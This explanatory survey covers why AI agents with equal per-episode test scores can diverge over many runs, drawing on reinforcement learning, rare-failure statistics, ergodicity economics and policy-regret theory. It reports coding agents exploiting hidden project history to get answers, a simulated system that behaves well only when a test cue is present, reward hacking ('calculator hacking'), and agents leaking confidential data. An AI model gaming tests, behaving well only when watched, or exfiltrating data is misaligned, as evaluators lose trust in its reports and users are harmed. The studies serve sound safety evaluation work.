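# When AI behaviors that look the same in one episode diverge over many

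## Episodes, policies and what carries over between runs

An AI agent is a program that works toward a goal by repeatedly reading its situation and acting on it. Developers mostly test agents on separate tasks, each from the same clean start, and count how many they complete. In ordinary use, an agent does task after task among the same files, for the same users and sometimes against the same competitors. Two agents with equal scores on the clean-start tasks can have very different total results there. Research on why this happens comes from machine learning, economics, experiments on online platforms and, more recently, trials that leave AI agents running for weeks.

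Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward.

### The basic terms

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its actions from what it observes. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) explain it with a video app in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*. A person could write the app's policy by hand, such as "play a recent video on the topic the user most often watches to the end." Or an algorithm could learn a policy, a function from the whole viewing history to the next video, by adjusting it until total watch time goes up. Either way, the policy also covers situations that have never come up.

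An *episode* is one run of a task, with a defined start and end, that the tester scores separately. Examples are one game of chess and one attempt to fix a software bug. A *reset* returns the system and its surroundings to the same starting state before each episode. *Per-episode evaluation* scores separate episodes, usually after a reset, and averages the scores. The *cumulative outcome* is the total or final result of many consecutive episodes in the same setting. *Carry-over* is anything an episode leaves behind that affects a later one, such as a file, a note in the agent's memory, or a change in a user's habits or a rival's prices.

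Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference between the two measurements with a cleaning robot. Testers can put the robot in a messy home, grade how well it cleans, and start again from the same mess. Or they can leave it in one home and measure how clean the home stays. Formally, this second measurement is the average reward per step over an unlimited run with a single start. Sharma and colleagues note that a learning algorithm can typically optimize only one of the two, so developers have to decide which kind of performance they want from the robot.

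For agents with a memory, episodic and sequential evaluation differ only in what the memory contains at the start of each question. *Beyond Episodic Evaluation* (2026) tests agents that answer questions about the rooms they move through. Its episodic protocol clears the memory before every question, while its sequential protocol carries the memory over from one question to the next.

### Why testers reset

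Agents change the environments they work in, so without a reset, an agent's early actions would make its later tasks easier or harder, and two agents would soon be taking different tests. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a set of tasks on Apple desktop computers, runs each task in its own container (a sealed-off software environment) and then discards the container. Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly gives each test sample its own sandbox so that samples do not interfere with one another, according to AISI's *Sandboxing* guide.

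The statistics also depend on the reset. Bowling and Elelimy point out in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that episodes let a tester draw independent samples of the reward a fixed policy receives. Ordinary error bars are valid for such samples. For a true success rate of 95%, a test of 200 independent episodes has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

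Independent episodes can run in parallel. *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce the computations in published research, has 270 tasks with a limit of two hours each. Running them on separate virtual machines took a little over two hours in total, when running them one after another could have taken over 20 days. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. Runs in a sequence with carry-over must happen in order, because run 50 needs whatever run 49 left. Testers can start many sequences at once, but each one still takes as long as all its runs combined.

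Resets prevent one kind of contamination, in which agents reuse an exploit they found on an earlier task. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents through long series of tasks in one continuous session. In a pilot with a faulty setup, which they excluded from their results, the agents discovered on early tasks that they could recover the correct answers from hidden project history, and by the third task they succeeded every time. The exploit never appeared when each task had a fresh session. The resets protected the score, but they also kept the testers from learning that their agents would do this.

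A full reset is sometimes impractical or impossible. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that a complete reset takes several minutes for phone agents, and that a social media post stays up even after the phone is reset. Bowling and Elelimy argue more generally that nobody can return the real world to an earlier state, so an expected score over repeated fresh starts describes an experiment that never happens in deployment. They concede that leaderboards may have to keep using such scores.

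### What "indistinguishable in a single episode" means

Two systems match weakly in a single episode if they produce the same distribution of scores from every tested starting state. They match strictly if they also produce the same distribution of observed actions, so that someone reading the logs could not tell which system made them. Systems with the same scores can still act differently. For example, *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found that coding agents with similar solve rates could follow substantially different workflows.

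Even the stricter sense falls short of having the same policy, because it covers only the states that come up from the tested starts. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) proves this with a very small example. A controller has to keep a number x between −1 and 1 for at least eight steps. At each step x grows by a tenth and the controller adds a correction a:

next x = 1.1x + a

A sound controller always sets a = −0.6x, which halves x at each step. A flawed controller does the same while x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but does nothing when x is outside that range. If every test starts inside the range, x stays there, and the two controllers produce identical actions, states and scores however many tests anyone runs. If a test starts at 0.6, the sound controller still succeeds, but the flawed one lets x grow past 1 within six steps. Over starting points spread evenly from −0.95 to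 0.95, the sound controller always succeeds and the flawed one succeeds about 53% of the time.

The example is artificial, but the same pattern has been found in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that predictors with equal accuracy on data kept back from training often diverged widely in real-world settings. Training can miss such differences too. *Norms at a Price* (2026) observes that if two policies behave identically on every episode that a training process scores, the process gives them the same value and the same updates. Their behavior elsewhere then depends on inductive bias, the tendencies that come with the model's design and training method. For example, if an agent has trained only on episodes that start with a clean workspace, training has never corrected what it does in a cluttered one.

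In the controller proof, someone outside the system picks the wider set of starting points. With carry-over, the system's own earlier runs determine them, and systems can diverge in two ways. They may earn the same score but leave different things in the workspace, which a tester could find by inspecting it after one run. Or they may match in every respect on the first run, including what they leave behind, and differ only in how they handle a workspace that already has something in it. Inspecting first runs would not reveal this second kind of difference.

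A large sample does not help with the harder case, in which a system behaves well only when a certain cue is present and every test includes that cue. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) simulates such a system and one that behaves well in general, over 100,000 episodes each. In the simulated test, where the cue was always present, the generally well-behaved system failed in 0.009% of episodes and the cue-dependent one in 0.008%. In simulated deployment, where the cue was sometimes absent, the rates were 0.024% and 48.381%. The simulation shows that such a pair is possible but does not measure how common it is. Still, every reset test supplies one such cue, a clean session with no history.

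### An invented example

In a made-up example, two agents, A and B, do office tasks, and both succeed 95% of the time from a fresh start. A leaves the workspace as it found it. Each run of B, successful or not, leaves some clutter, such as duplicate files and stale calendar entries, and this clutter lowers the success rate of every later run by 0.1 percentage points.

With a reset before each run, both agents succeed 95% of the time, however many runs are tested. Without resets, B's chance of success on run k is 95% minus 0.1 percentage points for each of the k − 1 runs before it. Over 200 runs, this lowers B's expected number of successes by 0.001 × (0 + 1 + … + 199) = 19.9.

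| Runs in a row | A: expected successes | B: expected successes | B: success rate in the last run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 95.0% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 94.1% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 46.3 | 90.1% |
| 200 | 190 | 170.1 | 75.1% |

The shortfall grows roughly with the square of the number of runs, so a moderately long trial can miss it. At 50 runs, the expected shortfall is a little over one success, well within random variation. At 200 runs, it is about 20 successes, more than three times the typical random variation in the difference between the two totals.

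### Four sources of divergence

B's clutter is one way totals can diverge, but the simplest is repetition, which needs no carry-over between runs. Although the odds stay the same on every run, a failure too rare to show up in a few hundred test episodes becomes likely over enough runs, and some failures cannot be undone.

Effects can also carry over between runs because an environment or a population responds to what the system does. A workspace fills up, or users come to rely on an assistant and check its work less. Later runs then depend on the system's earlier behavior, so a comparison with another policy has to account for the different responses that policy would have caused. The measure called policy regret is based on this idea.

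The system may also change itself. Many agents now keep notes, write tools for later use or receive new training from their experience, and in experiments on such agents, mistakes persist along with knowledge. Froger and colleagues describe a session in which an agent wrote a script for fetching contacts that stopped at 130 records, then reused it in later tasks without removing the limit. Operators also change agents. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) notes that upgrading the underlying model and flushing or migrating memory both affect knowledge that the agent stored earlier.

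Finally, other agents adapt. A pricing program may do well against a rival with fixed prices, but once the rival is also learning, each program is part of the other's environment. Unlike a workspace that fills up, the rival revises its policy to serve its own aims. In real markets and on real platforms, a single system can be subject to all of these sources at once.

These sources overlap with an older distinction between types of feedback. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a running document in which developers record what a deployed system optimizes and how its effects develop. They separate three types, and the earlier white paper by Gilbert and colleagues illustrates them with a thermostat:

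- *Control feedback* runs from the observed state to the action. A thermostat reads the temperature and switches the furnace on or off, many times a second, by a rule that stays the same. In a chatbot, the fixed language model that turns the text so far into the next words plays this part.
- *Behavioral feedback* runs from the results to the policy. A smart thermostat revises its own switching rule after seeing how steady the room was. A developer who retrains a chatbot on users' ratings closes the same loop by hand.
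- *Exogenous feedback* runs through the world outside the system's specification. Smart thermostats may change what people regard as a comfortable home, or shift the electrical load of a whole town, and so alter the conditions under which every thermostat works.

A test that resets after each episode includes control feedback within the episode but removes most other feedback. Repetition alone involves only control feedback. Self-change is behavioral feedback, while responsive populations and adapting rivals usually count as exogenous feedback.

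B's clutter is harder to classify. It is exogenous if the designer's specification covers one task, but part of the state if the specification covers all 200 runs. In the second case, a learning algorithm could discover that tidying up increases its reward. Gilbert and colleagues allow for this in principle, given rich enough observations and a long enough planning horizon, but doubt it is possible in practice. So part of what looks like a fact about the system depends on where someone decided that an episode ends.

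### The certification question

Suppose a developer has a success rate from reset tests and wants to say what N runs in deployment will bring. Let q₁ be the success rate from the situations in which the first run begins, q₂ the rate from those in which the second begins, and so on, where a "situation" includes files, memory, users and rivals. The expected number of successes is q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N. Reset tests estimate q₁. Multiplying that estimate by N is correct if all the later rates equal q₁, and in a test the reset makes them equal. In deployment the developer has to assume it, or something close to it. Spelled out, the assumptions are these:

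- Later runs begin in situations like the tested ones, or in situations that differ only in ways that do not affect success.
- The system keeps the same policy throughout, or changes it only in ways that the tests covered.
- The score includes everything that matters in the long run. B's clutter was a cost from the first run, but the score left it out.
- The test was large enough to catch failures that are rare in one run and serious over N.

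That is enough to calculate an expected total. To calculate the chance of an unusually bad total, the developer also needs to know whether failures are independent or clustered.

Limiting the drift between runs is enough; exact sameness isn't necessary. If each run lowers the success rate of every later run by at most d, the expected number of successes over N runs is at least Nq₁ − dN(N − 1)/2, where q₁ is the starting success rate. An agent with B's starting rate would average 190 successes over 200 runs without drift. To guarantee an expected total of at least 185, d must be no more than about 0.025 percentage points. Reset episodes can't be used to estimate d, because the reset removes the effect that d measures.

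Testing runs in pairs, with no reset before the second, would be a very inefficient way to tell the agents apart. It would take about 365,000 pairs to shrink the margin of error to the size of B's 0.1-point drop, whereas one unbroken sequence of 200 runs from each agent would usually show the difference.

Whether real agents meet the assumption seems to vary by model, and episode scores may not reveal the difference. Froger and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 70.9% and 70.1% on a set of personal-assistant tasks when each task started fresh. Across that set and two others, removing the resets changed GPT-5.4's average score by at most 0.3 points but lowered DeepSeek v4 Pro's by 5.9.

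## What repetition alone does to small risks and gains

Repetition can turn a good score into a bad total even if nothing carries over between runs. Take a system that keeps the same policy, begins every run in the same kind of situation, and fails each run with the same probability p, whatever happened in the others. One run goes well with probability 1 − p. Because the runs are independent, all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

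chance of at least one failure in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, this chance is about 10% over 100 runs, 63% over 1,000 and 99.995% over 10,000.

### What a clean test rules out

Testers have to estimate the failure rate p, and when failures are rare, they may see none in a test. A system passes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If p is higher, more than 95% of such tests will include at least one failure. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure, and call this the *rule of three*.

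After 3,000 clean episodes the limit is 0.1%, which still allows ten expected failures in 10,000 uses. Bringing that down to one takes 30,000 clean episodes. If even one failure would be a disaster, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of any failure in 10,000 uses, the test needs about 584,000 clean episodes, or 58 for every planned use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

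### Failures that come in clusters

The formula assumes that failures are independent, which single-episode tests cannot check. Suppose two policies are each used at many companies, for 100 episodes per company. The first fails at random in 1% of episodes everywhere. The second works perfectly at 99% of companies and fails in every episode at the remaining 1%, perhaps because of a setting in their software. Both average one failure per 100 episodes. But a company using the first policy has a 63% chance of at least one failure, while a company using the second has a 1% chance of failure in all 100 episodes and otherwise has none.

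Nothing carries over between episodes here. The failures at an unlucky company share a cause that was there from the start.

A tester who runs one episode at each of many companies can't tell the two policies apart, because both fail 1% of the time and the results have the same distribution however large the sample. Running every episode at a single company doesn't solve this, since there is a 99% chance that the second policy would never fail there. The tester has to sample many companies and run at least two episodes at each. With 1,000 companies, either policy fails in about ten of the first episodes. The second policy then fails again at those same companies, while the first has only about a 10% chance of failing twice at even one company.

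When failures cluster by company, the n in the rule of three is the number of companies, not episodes. A test with 100 clean episodes at each of 30 companies has 3,000 clean episodes, but it only puts an upper limit of about 10% on the share of bad companies.

Which policy is worse depends on the harm. Across 1,000 companies, both policies produce about 1,000 failures, but the first spreads them over about 630 companies, while the second concentrates them on about ten. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which passers-by might destroy a delivery robot. The risk differs between a small town and a big city, and each robot stays in one of them, so a policy that is best for the average of the two may be wrong for both.

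### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Since direct testing takes so many runs, researchers have looked for ways to estimate rates that are too low to observe. Jones and colleagues start from the fact that a language model chooses its output partly at random, so a query that got a harmless answer may still have some chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad output is

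1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from the few riskiest queries, and a large deployment will probably include riskier queries than any in the test. To predict how risky, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores in the test, fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend the line. In one set of experiments, the queries were requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also found that the combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful output.

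The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries score highest. They also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, which stops being true if an adversary adapts to the model. They would miss a failure that has a rare trigger if there were no sign of it in the test queries. Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations up to a factor of about 1,000, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion in deployment is a factor of a million.

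Other methods sample rare outputs using less compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes altering a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that often produces harmful outputs. The tester samples from this version, then weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reach rare events in stages. A tester might keep the prompts that produced the worst tenth of responses, generate variations on them, and repeat the process. After three stages, the tester reaches responses that would occur once in a thousand ordinary samples. With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models produce runaway, overlong responses. However,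 their prompts are artificial strings of words and word fragments, and they warn that the results are not estimates of deployment rates.

To get realistic prompts, OpenAI used past ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off conversations with an older model after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior and compared the resulting forecasts with the rates after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

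The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error mostly to differences between the simulated and real environments. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

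Williams and colleagues also found that misbehavior rates often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may explain some of this. Treating p as constant is therefore an approximation. Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior was about 0.003%, so one that occurred in just under 30 of every million conversations could still go undetected.

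### States that cannot be left

So far, the system has continued after each failure. If a failure instead puts it in an *absorbing state*, which a process can enter but never leave, the system also loses everything that would have come afterward.

Baumann and colleagues' delivery robot shows the effect on a total. The robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but has a 1% chance per trip that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, so a test that starts every trip with a working robot favors the direct route. With only one robot, the expected total over n trips on the direct route is

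90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ)

This sum never exceeds 8,910 points, while the safe route adds 80 points on every trip. The direct route has the higher expected total for up to 22 trips, and the safe route does for 23 or more.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, apply the idea to language-model agents. They did 357 runs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, such as exporting databases, writing to clients and fixing code. After each step they rated the run's risk as safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The rating depended on the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether anyone could undo its actions. Sending confidential data over a network counted as a violation. The violated level is absorbing, meaning that a run can't leave it, because data can't be recalled once it has been sent.

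Dhodapkar and Pishori then estimated how often runs moved from each level to each of the others, and used these rates to model the runs as a *Markov chain*, a process in which the next step depends only on the current state. They conclude that every agent left unsupervised will eventually violate safety.

That conclusion follows from how they built the model. In their chain, runs never return to a lower level, and a run at the critical level has a 7% chance of violation at every step. Any fixed chance above zero makes failure certain over an unlimited number of steps. Failure is no longer certain if the chance shrinks quickly enough. For example, if it is 1% at the first step and halves at each later step, the total chance of ever failing stays below 2%. The runs lasted between 2 and 25 steps, which is too short to show how the chance changes over thousands of steps.

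The data are more informative about the next few steps. In research and communication tasks, a run at the mild level had an 85% chance of violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any level. These figures have problems too:

- The labels came mostly from the tools an agent used and the files it opened. They could not show whether the agent had removed private details before sending an email, so the violation rate of 100% in communication tasks may be too high.
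- Dhodapkar and Pishori designed every task to include opportunities for a violation.
- A statistical test rejected the assumption that only the current level matters. Adding the previous level raised the accuracy of next-step predictions from 75.3% to 81.6%, though it made no difference to how many violations their monitoring system caught.

The steps are also all within single runs, so the study gives no evidence on whether risk carries over from one run to the next.

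### Gains that multiply

Average gains can mislead too. A gamble might multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, the same as for an investment with a guaranteed return of 5% per round. After 100 rounds, $1 in the investment grows to about $131. The gamble has the same mean, but its median outcome is about half a cent. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so 50 of each multiply it by 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.

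The gamblers' mean is high because a few of them win enormous amounts. About 14% of gamblers finish with more than they started with, and about 1% beat the investor. More than half of the mean comes from sequences with at least 71 heads, which occur about once in 62,000 sequences. Even a test of a thousand full-length sequences would usually give an average far below $131.

The trouble comes from staking everything each time. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, compare this gamble with one in which the player wins 50 cents or loses 40 cents per round, whatever the player's wealth. Those results add up instead of multiplying, and over a long run nearly every player gains about 5 cents per round. A player can also stake a fixed share of current wealth:

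| Share staked each round | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 25% | $3.46 | $1.86 |
| 50% | $11.81 | $1.00 |
| 100% | $131.50 | $0.005 |

The mean is highest when the player stakes everything, while the median is highest at 25%.

Single rounds contain enough information to detect this, unlike with clustered failures, but averaging the multipliers discards that information. A tester who records each multiplier can instead average the logarithms, which gives about −0.053 per round for the gamble and +0.049 for the investment. This works as long as the tester knows that the results will multiply.

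### The dispute over ergodicity

Ole Peters and his colleagues have based a broad criticism of economics on this gamble. In their usage, a quantity is *ergodic* if its average across many parallel copies of a process equals its long-run average in a single copy. The gambler's wealth is not ergodic. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, argue that an average over all possible gamblers is irrelevant to someone who lives through only one sequence of tosses. In their model, people maximize the long-run growth rate of their wealth.

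Economists usually model risky choices with *expected utility*. They assign each possible outcome a value, its utility, and assume people choose the option with the highest average utility. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a person refuses to stake everything on the coin, just as someone who maximizes growth would. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply to Peters that expected utility ranks probability distributions over outcomes. It can apply to a single decision and assumes nothing about averages over time, so it does not need ergodicity.

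Doctor and colleagues also offer a counterexample to maximizing growth. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round and leaves almost nothing. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 99.99% in each round, and otherwise divides it by a number with 200,000 zeros. B has the lower average growth rate because its rare loss is so large, but more than 99.9% of the time it leaves the person with $10 million. The loss would typically take thousands of rounds to occur, so the growth rate is a poor guide when the number of rounds is small.

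Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on how much of a portfolio to hold in stocks. Maximizing growth gives everyone the same share. A standard expected-utility model divides that share by the person's degree of risk aversion, so the theories agree only when risk aversion equals 1 (logarithmic utility). Toda mainly objects that Peters's program makes few testable predictions.

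Peters and Adamou show that the two theories can also agree for a broad class of utility functions. For each one, there is some way for wealth to evolve under which maximizing expected utility also maximizes growth. Peters and Adamou still attribute risk aversion to how a person's wealth changes over time, while most economists treat it as a personal preference. Peters and Adamou say their view is testable, since changing how wealth evolves should change how cautious people appear, and they cite experiments that found this. Doctor and colleagues had objected to an earlier experiment of this kind, which paid out on only 10 of 312 rounds, chosen at random. They argue that uncertainty about the final payment could explain the participants' extra caution.

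The economists are right that expected utility can reject the gamble without any assumption about ergodicity. Peters's argument is stronger against maximizing expected total reward, the usual objective in reinforcement learning. Even there, it does not apply to every long-run failure. It applies to the coin gamble, where the expected total favors staking everything however many rounds the calculation covers, but not to the delivery robot, whose expected total favors the safe route once the calculation covers enough trips.

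### Training for one long sequence

Baumann and colleagues report that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, free to choose its stake in the coin gamble, learned policies that still lost money over time. They review several remedies. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) proposes learning from data a transformation of the running total, similar to a logarithm, and training the agent to increase the transformed total. *Beyond expected value* (2025) adds an estimate of the long-run growth rate to the usual objective, with an adjustable weight. Another approach lengthens the training episode without changing the rewards, so that the agent faces the same choice many times in each episode and learns from the combined result.

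Each of these methods did better than standard training in the coin gamble. So far, researchers have tried them only in simple settings, such as simulations of a robot arm and a moon landing. Baumann and colleagues add that the field has no principled way to measure how far ordinary benchmarks are from ergodic, so nobody knows how often average scores mislead in this way.

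## Theory of environments that respond to past actions

Repetition alone involves no reaction from the system's environment, but when the environment does react, a fair comparison of two policies has to count the reactions each would cause.

### Standard regret and policy regret

Theorists study this problem in *online learning*. In each of T rounds, a learner picks an action and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. A round can be a single decision or a whole episode, in which case the action is the policy used for that episode. The environment that sets the losses is called an "adversary", though it need not be hostile. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) lets the loss in round t depend on all the learner's actions up to and including that round. The loss is then fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), where xₜ is the action in round t.

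*Regret* is the gap between the learner's total loss and that of the best single action, repeated in every round. The standard formula is

standard regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

where the sums run over all T rounds. The second sum puts y in place of the current action but leaves the history as it was. That makes sense if the environment ignores the history, as the weather ignores a forecaster. If the environment reacts, the second sum describes something that can't happen: the environment responds to the learner's actual moves while the learner secretly plays y. *Policy regret* gives the alternative its own history:

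policy regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

Suppose an assistant sends a customer so many messages that the customer stops reading them. Every later message fails, so no other choice on any one day would have done better, and standard regret stops growing. Policy regret keeps growing, because the customer would still be reading the messages if the assistant had written rarely from the start. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can get low standard regret by finding an action that makes every alternative look bad and repeating it.

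### An environment that never forgives

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every environment. Suppose the learner's first action is y with probability p. The environment assigns a loss of 0 in round 1, then a loss of 1 in every later round if the first action was y, regardless of later actions. Otherwise, the loss is always 0. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is about pT, while repeating any other action from the start would have given a loss of 0. If there are only two actions, the learner must choose one of them first with probability at least 1/2, so an environment that penalizes that action gives an expected loss of about 500 or more over 1,000 rounds. Standard regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

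Every action here would get a perfect score in a one-round test with resets, but a two-round test in a copy of the environment would be enough to reveal the bad action. The theorem applies to learners that have no such copy and must choose their first action without knowing the rule.

### Blocks that outlast the environment's memory

Learning becomes possible if only recent actions affect the loss. An environment has memory m if its loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. For this case, Arora and colleagues divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ greater than m. The learner repeats one action for a whole block, and its learning algorithm then receives the block's average loss as if the block were a single round.

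In the first m rounds of a block, the environment may still be reacting to the previous block's action. After that, it charges exactly what it would have charged if the learner had played the current action all along. If the original algorithm has a standard regret of R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the block version is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

The first term is the algorithm's ordinary regret over T/τ blocks, each τ rounds long. The term mT/τ accounts for m contaminated rounds in every block, and the final τ accounts for an incomplete last block.

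If R(J) grows as J^q, the first term grows as T^q · τ^(1−q). Longer blocks increase this term but reduce the contamination. For a fixed m, the two grow at the same rate when τ is proportional to T^((1−q)/(2−q)), and policy regret then grows as T^(1/(2−q)).

Good algorithms for choosing among a fixed set of actions have q = 1/2, so the exponent becomes 1/(2 − 1/2) = 2/3, and the block length grows as T^(1/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, each block lasts 100 rounds and the regret is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 in an environment without memory. The regret per round is still only about 0.01, and it shrinks as T grows.

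The same reasoning applies to testing. Suppose customers react to a company's current message and its last 30, and the company wants to compare two messaging policies. If it switches policies every 30 messages, every result reflects a mixture of the two. If it switches every 300, at most 10% of the results are mixed, and it can discard the first 30 messages of each block, as Arora and colleagues do when they know m, the length of the environment's memory. Using a new customer for every message avoids the mixture but measures only how customers react to a first message. So a test block has to last longer than m, and a tester who doesn't know m has to assume an upper limit for it.

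### The cost of learning by switching

Blocks slow learning down, and in general some slowdown is unavoidable. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, rank environments by how much losses depend on the learner's past choices. In one example, an investor holds one stock at a time. If the investments are too small to move the market, past choices don't matter, and the investor can keep regret to about √T. If every trade carries a commission, the loss also depends on the previous choice. For a learner that sees only the results of its own choices, the worst-case regret then grows as T^(2/3). Their proof allowed losses to drift out of any fixed range. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for losses between 0 and 1.

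In both proofs, fluctuations that affect two actions equally hide a small gap between them. A learner that stays with one action sees only the fluctuations, so it has to switch to find the gap. With a million rounds and a gap of 0.01 per round, it needs on the order of 10,000 switches, each of which adds a loss of 1. If it switches much less often, it can't identify the better action, and it loses on the order of 10,000 from the gap instead.

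Gan (2026) showed in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* that the exact rate for this problem is (T/log T)^(2/3) for a fixed number of actions. Simple blocks miss this rate by a logarithmic factor. Gan's algorithm does better by giving more weight to observations close to a switch, where the shared fluctuations cancel best. This weighting suits an environment whose only memory is a known switching cost. If the environment reacts in unknown ways, the rounds just after a switch are contaminated, so a tester should trust them least.

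A learner's regret depends on how the environment combines past actions, as well as how many it remembers. In *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2014) study environments that combine the scores of the last two actions. If the loss is the average of the two scores, a learner can reach a regret of about √T. The rate is T^(2/3) again if the loss is the worse of the two, so that a poor choice can count in two rounds, or the better of the two, so that a good choice cancels out a poor one next to it.

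### When the two kinds of regret disagree

Low policy regret does not imply low standard regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with payoffs instead of losses. If a player's last two actions were the same, repeating that action earns 1/2 and changing it earns 1. If the last two actions differed, the player earns nothing, whatever the current action.

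Over 1,000 rounds, a player who always repeats the same action earns about 500. No fixed action could earn more, so the player's policy regret is zero. Standard regret is about 500, because in each round the other action would have earned 1. A player who changes action every round earns almost nothing but has almost no standard regret, because after those changes no choice in the current round would earn more. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, judging each round separately, with the history held fixed, leads to the wrong choice.

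The paper also states that no way of playing this game keeps both kinds of regret low, but the game as described has an exception. A player who changes action every second round earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which averages 1/2 and leaves no regret of either kind. The example therefore shows that the two measures can rank players in opposite orders, but not that they always conflict.

The same paper has a more reassuring result for opponents that pursue their own interests. If both players use *stable* learning algorithms with low standard regret, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last m moves hardly changes its next choice. Standard regret holds the opponent's behavior fixed, which introduces little error when the opponent barely reacts to recent moves. But the theorem's version of policy regret changes only the last m moves before each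 round, so it leaves out reactions that build up over a longer history. Those reactions may matter most for a system in use for years.

### Investments that pay off late

An environment whose response depends on all past actions can still be learnable if that response has a known shape. Lindner, Heidari and Krause (2021), in *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret*, apply this idea to decisions that change the people they affect. In one example, a city funds one of several communities in each period. The return from a community depends on how many times the city has funded it. It rises at first, by smaller and smaller steps, and may eventually fall.

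In a made-up case, community A returns 0.6 every time the city funds it. Community B returns 0.2 the first time and 0.02 more each time after that, up to a maximum of 0.9. A one-period trial favors A by three to one. If the city funds the same community every period, B's total catches up with A's after 42 periods, and after 100 periods B has returned 77.4 and A 60.

Standard algorithms tend to stay with A, because B looks worse whenever they try it. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm tries every community a few times, then projects each one's return by extending its latest growth in a straight line, up to the maximum of 1. It funds the community with the highest projected total for the remaining periods. After two rounds of funding for B, with 100 periods left, B's projected total is about 85 and A's is 60. With 30 periods left, A's is 18 and B's is 15.9, and A is in fact the better choice.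 If a community stops growing as projected, the algorithm stops funding it.

Lindner and colleagues prove that policy regret per period approaches zero as the number of periods grows, provided the city observes returns without noise. They also offer a method for noisy returns, but without a proof. The model assumes that the city wants the highest total return, though they stress that need and rights should often come first.

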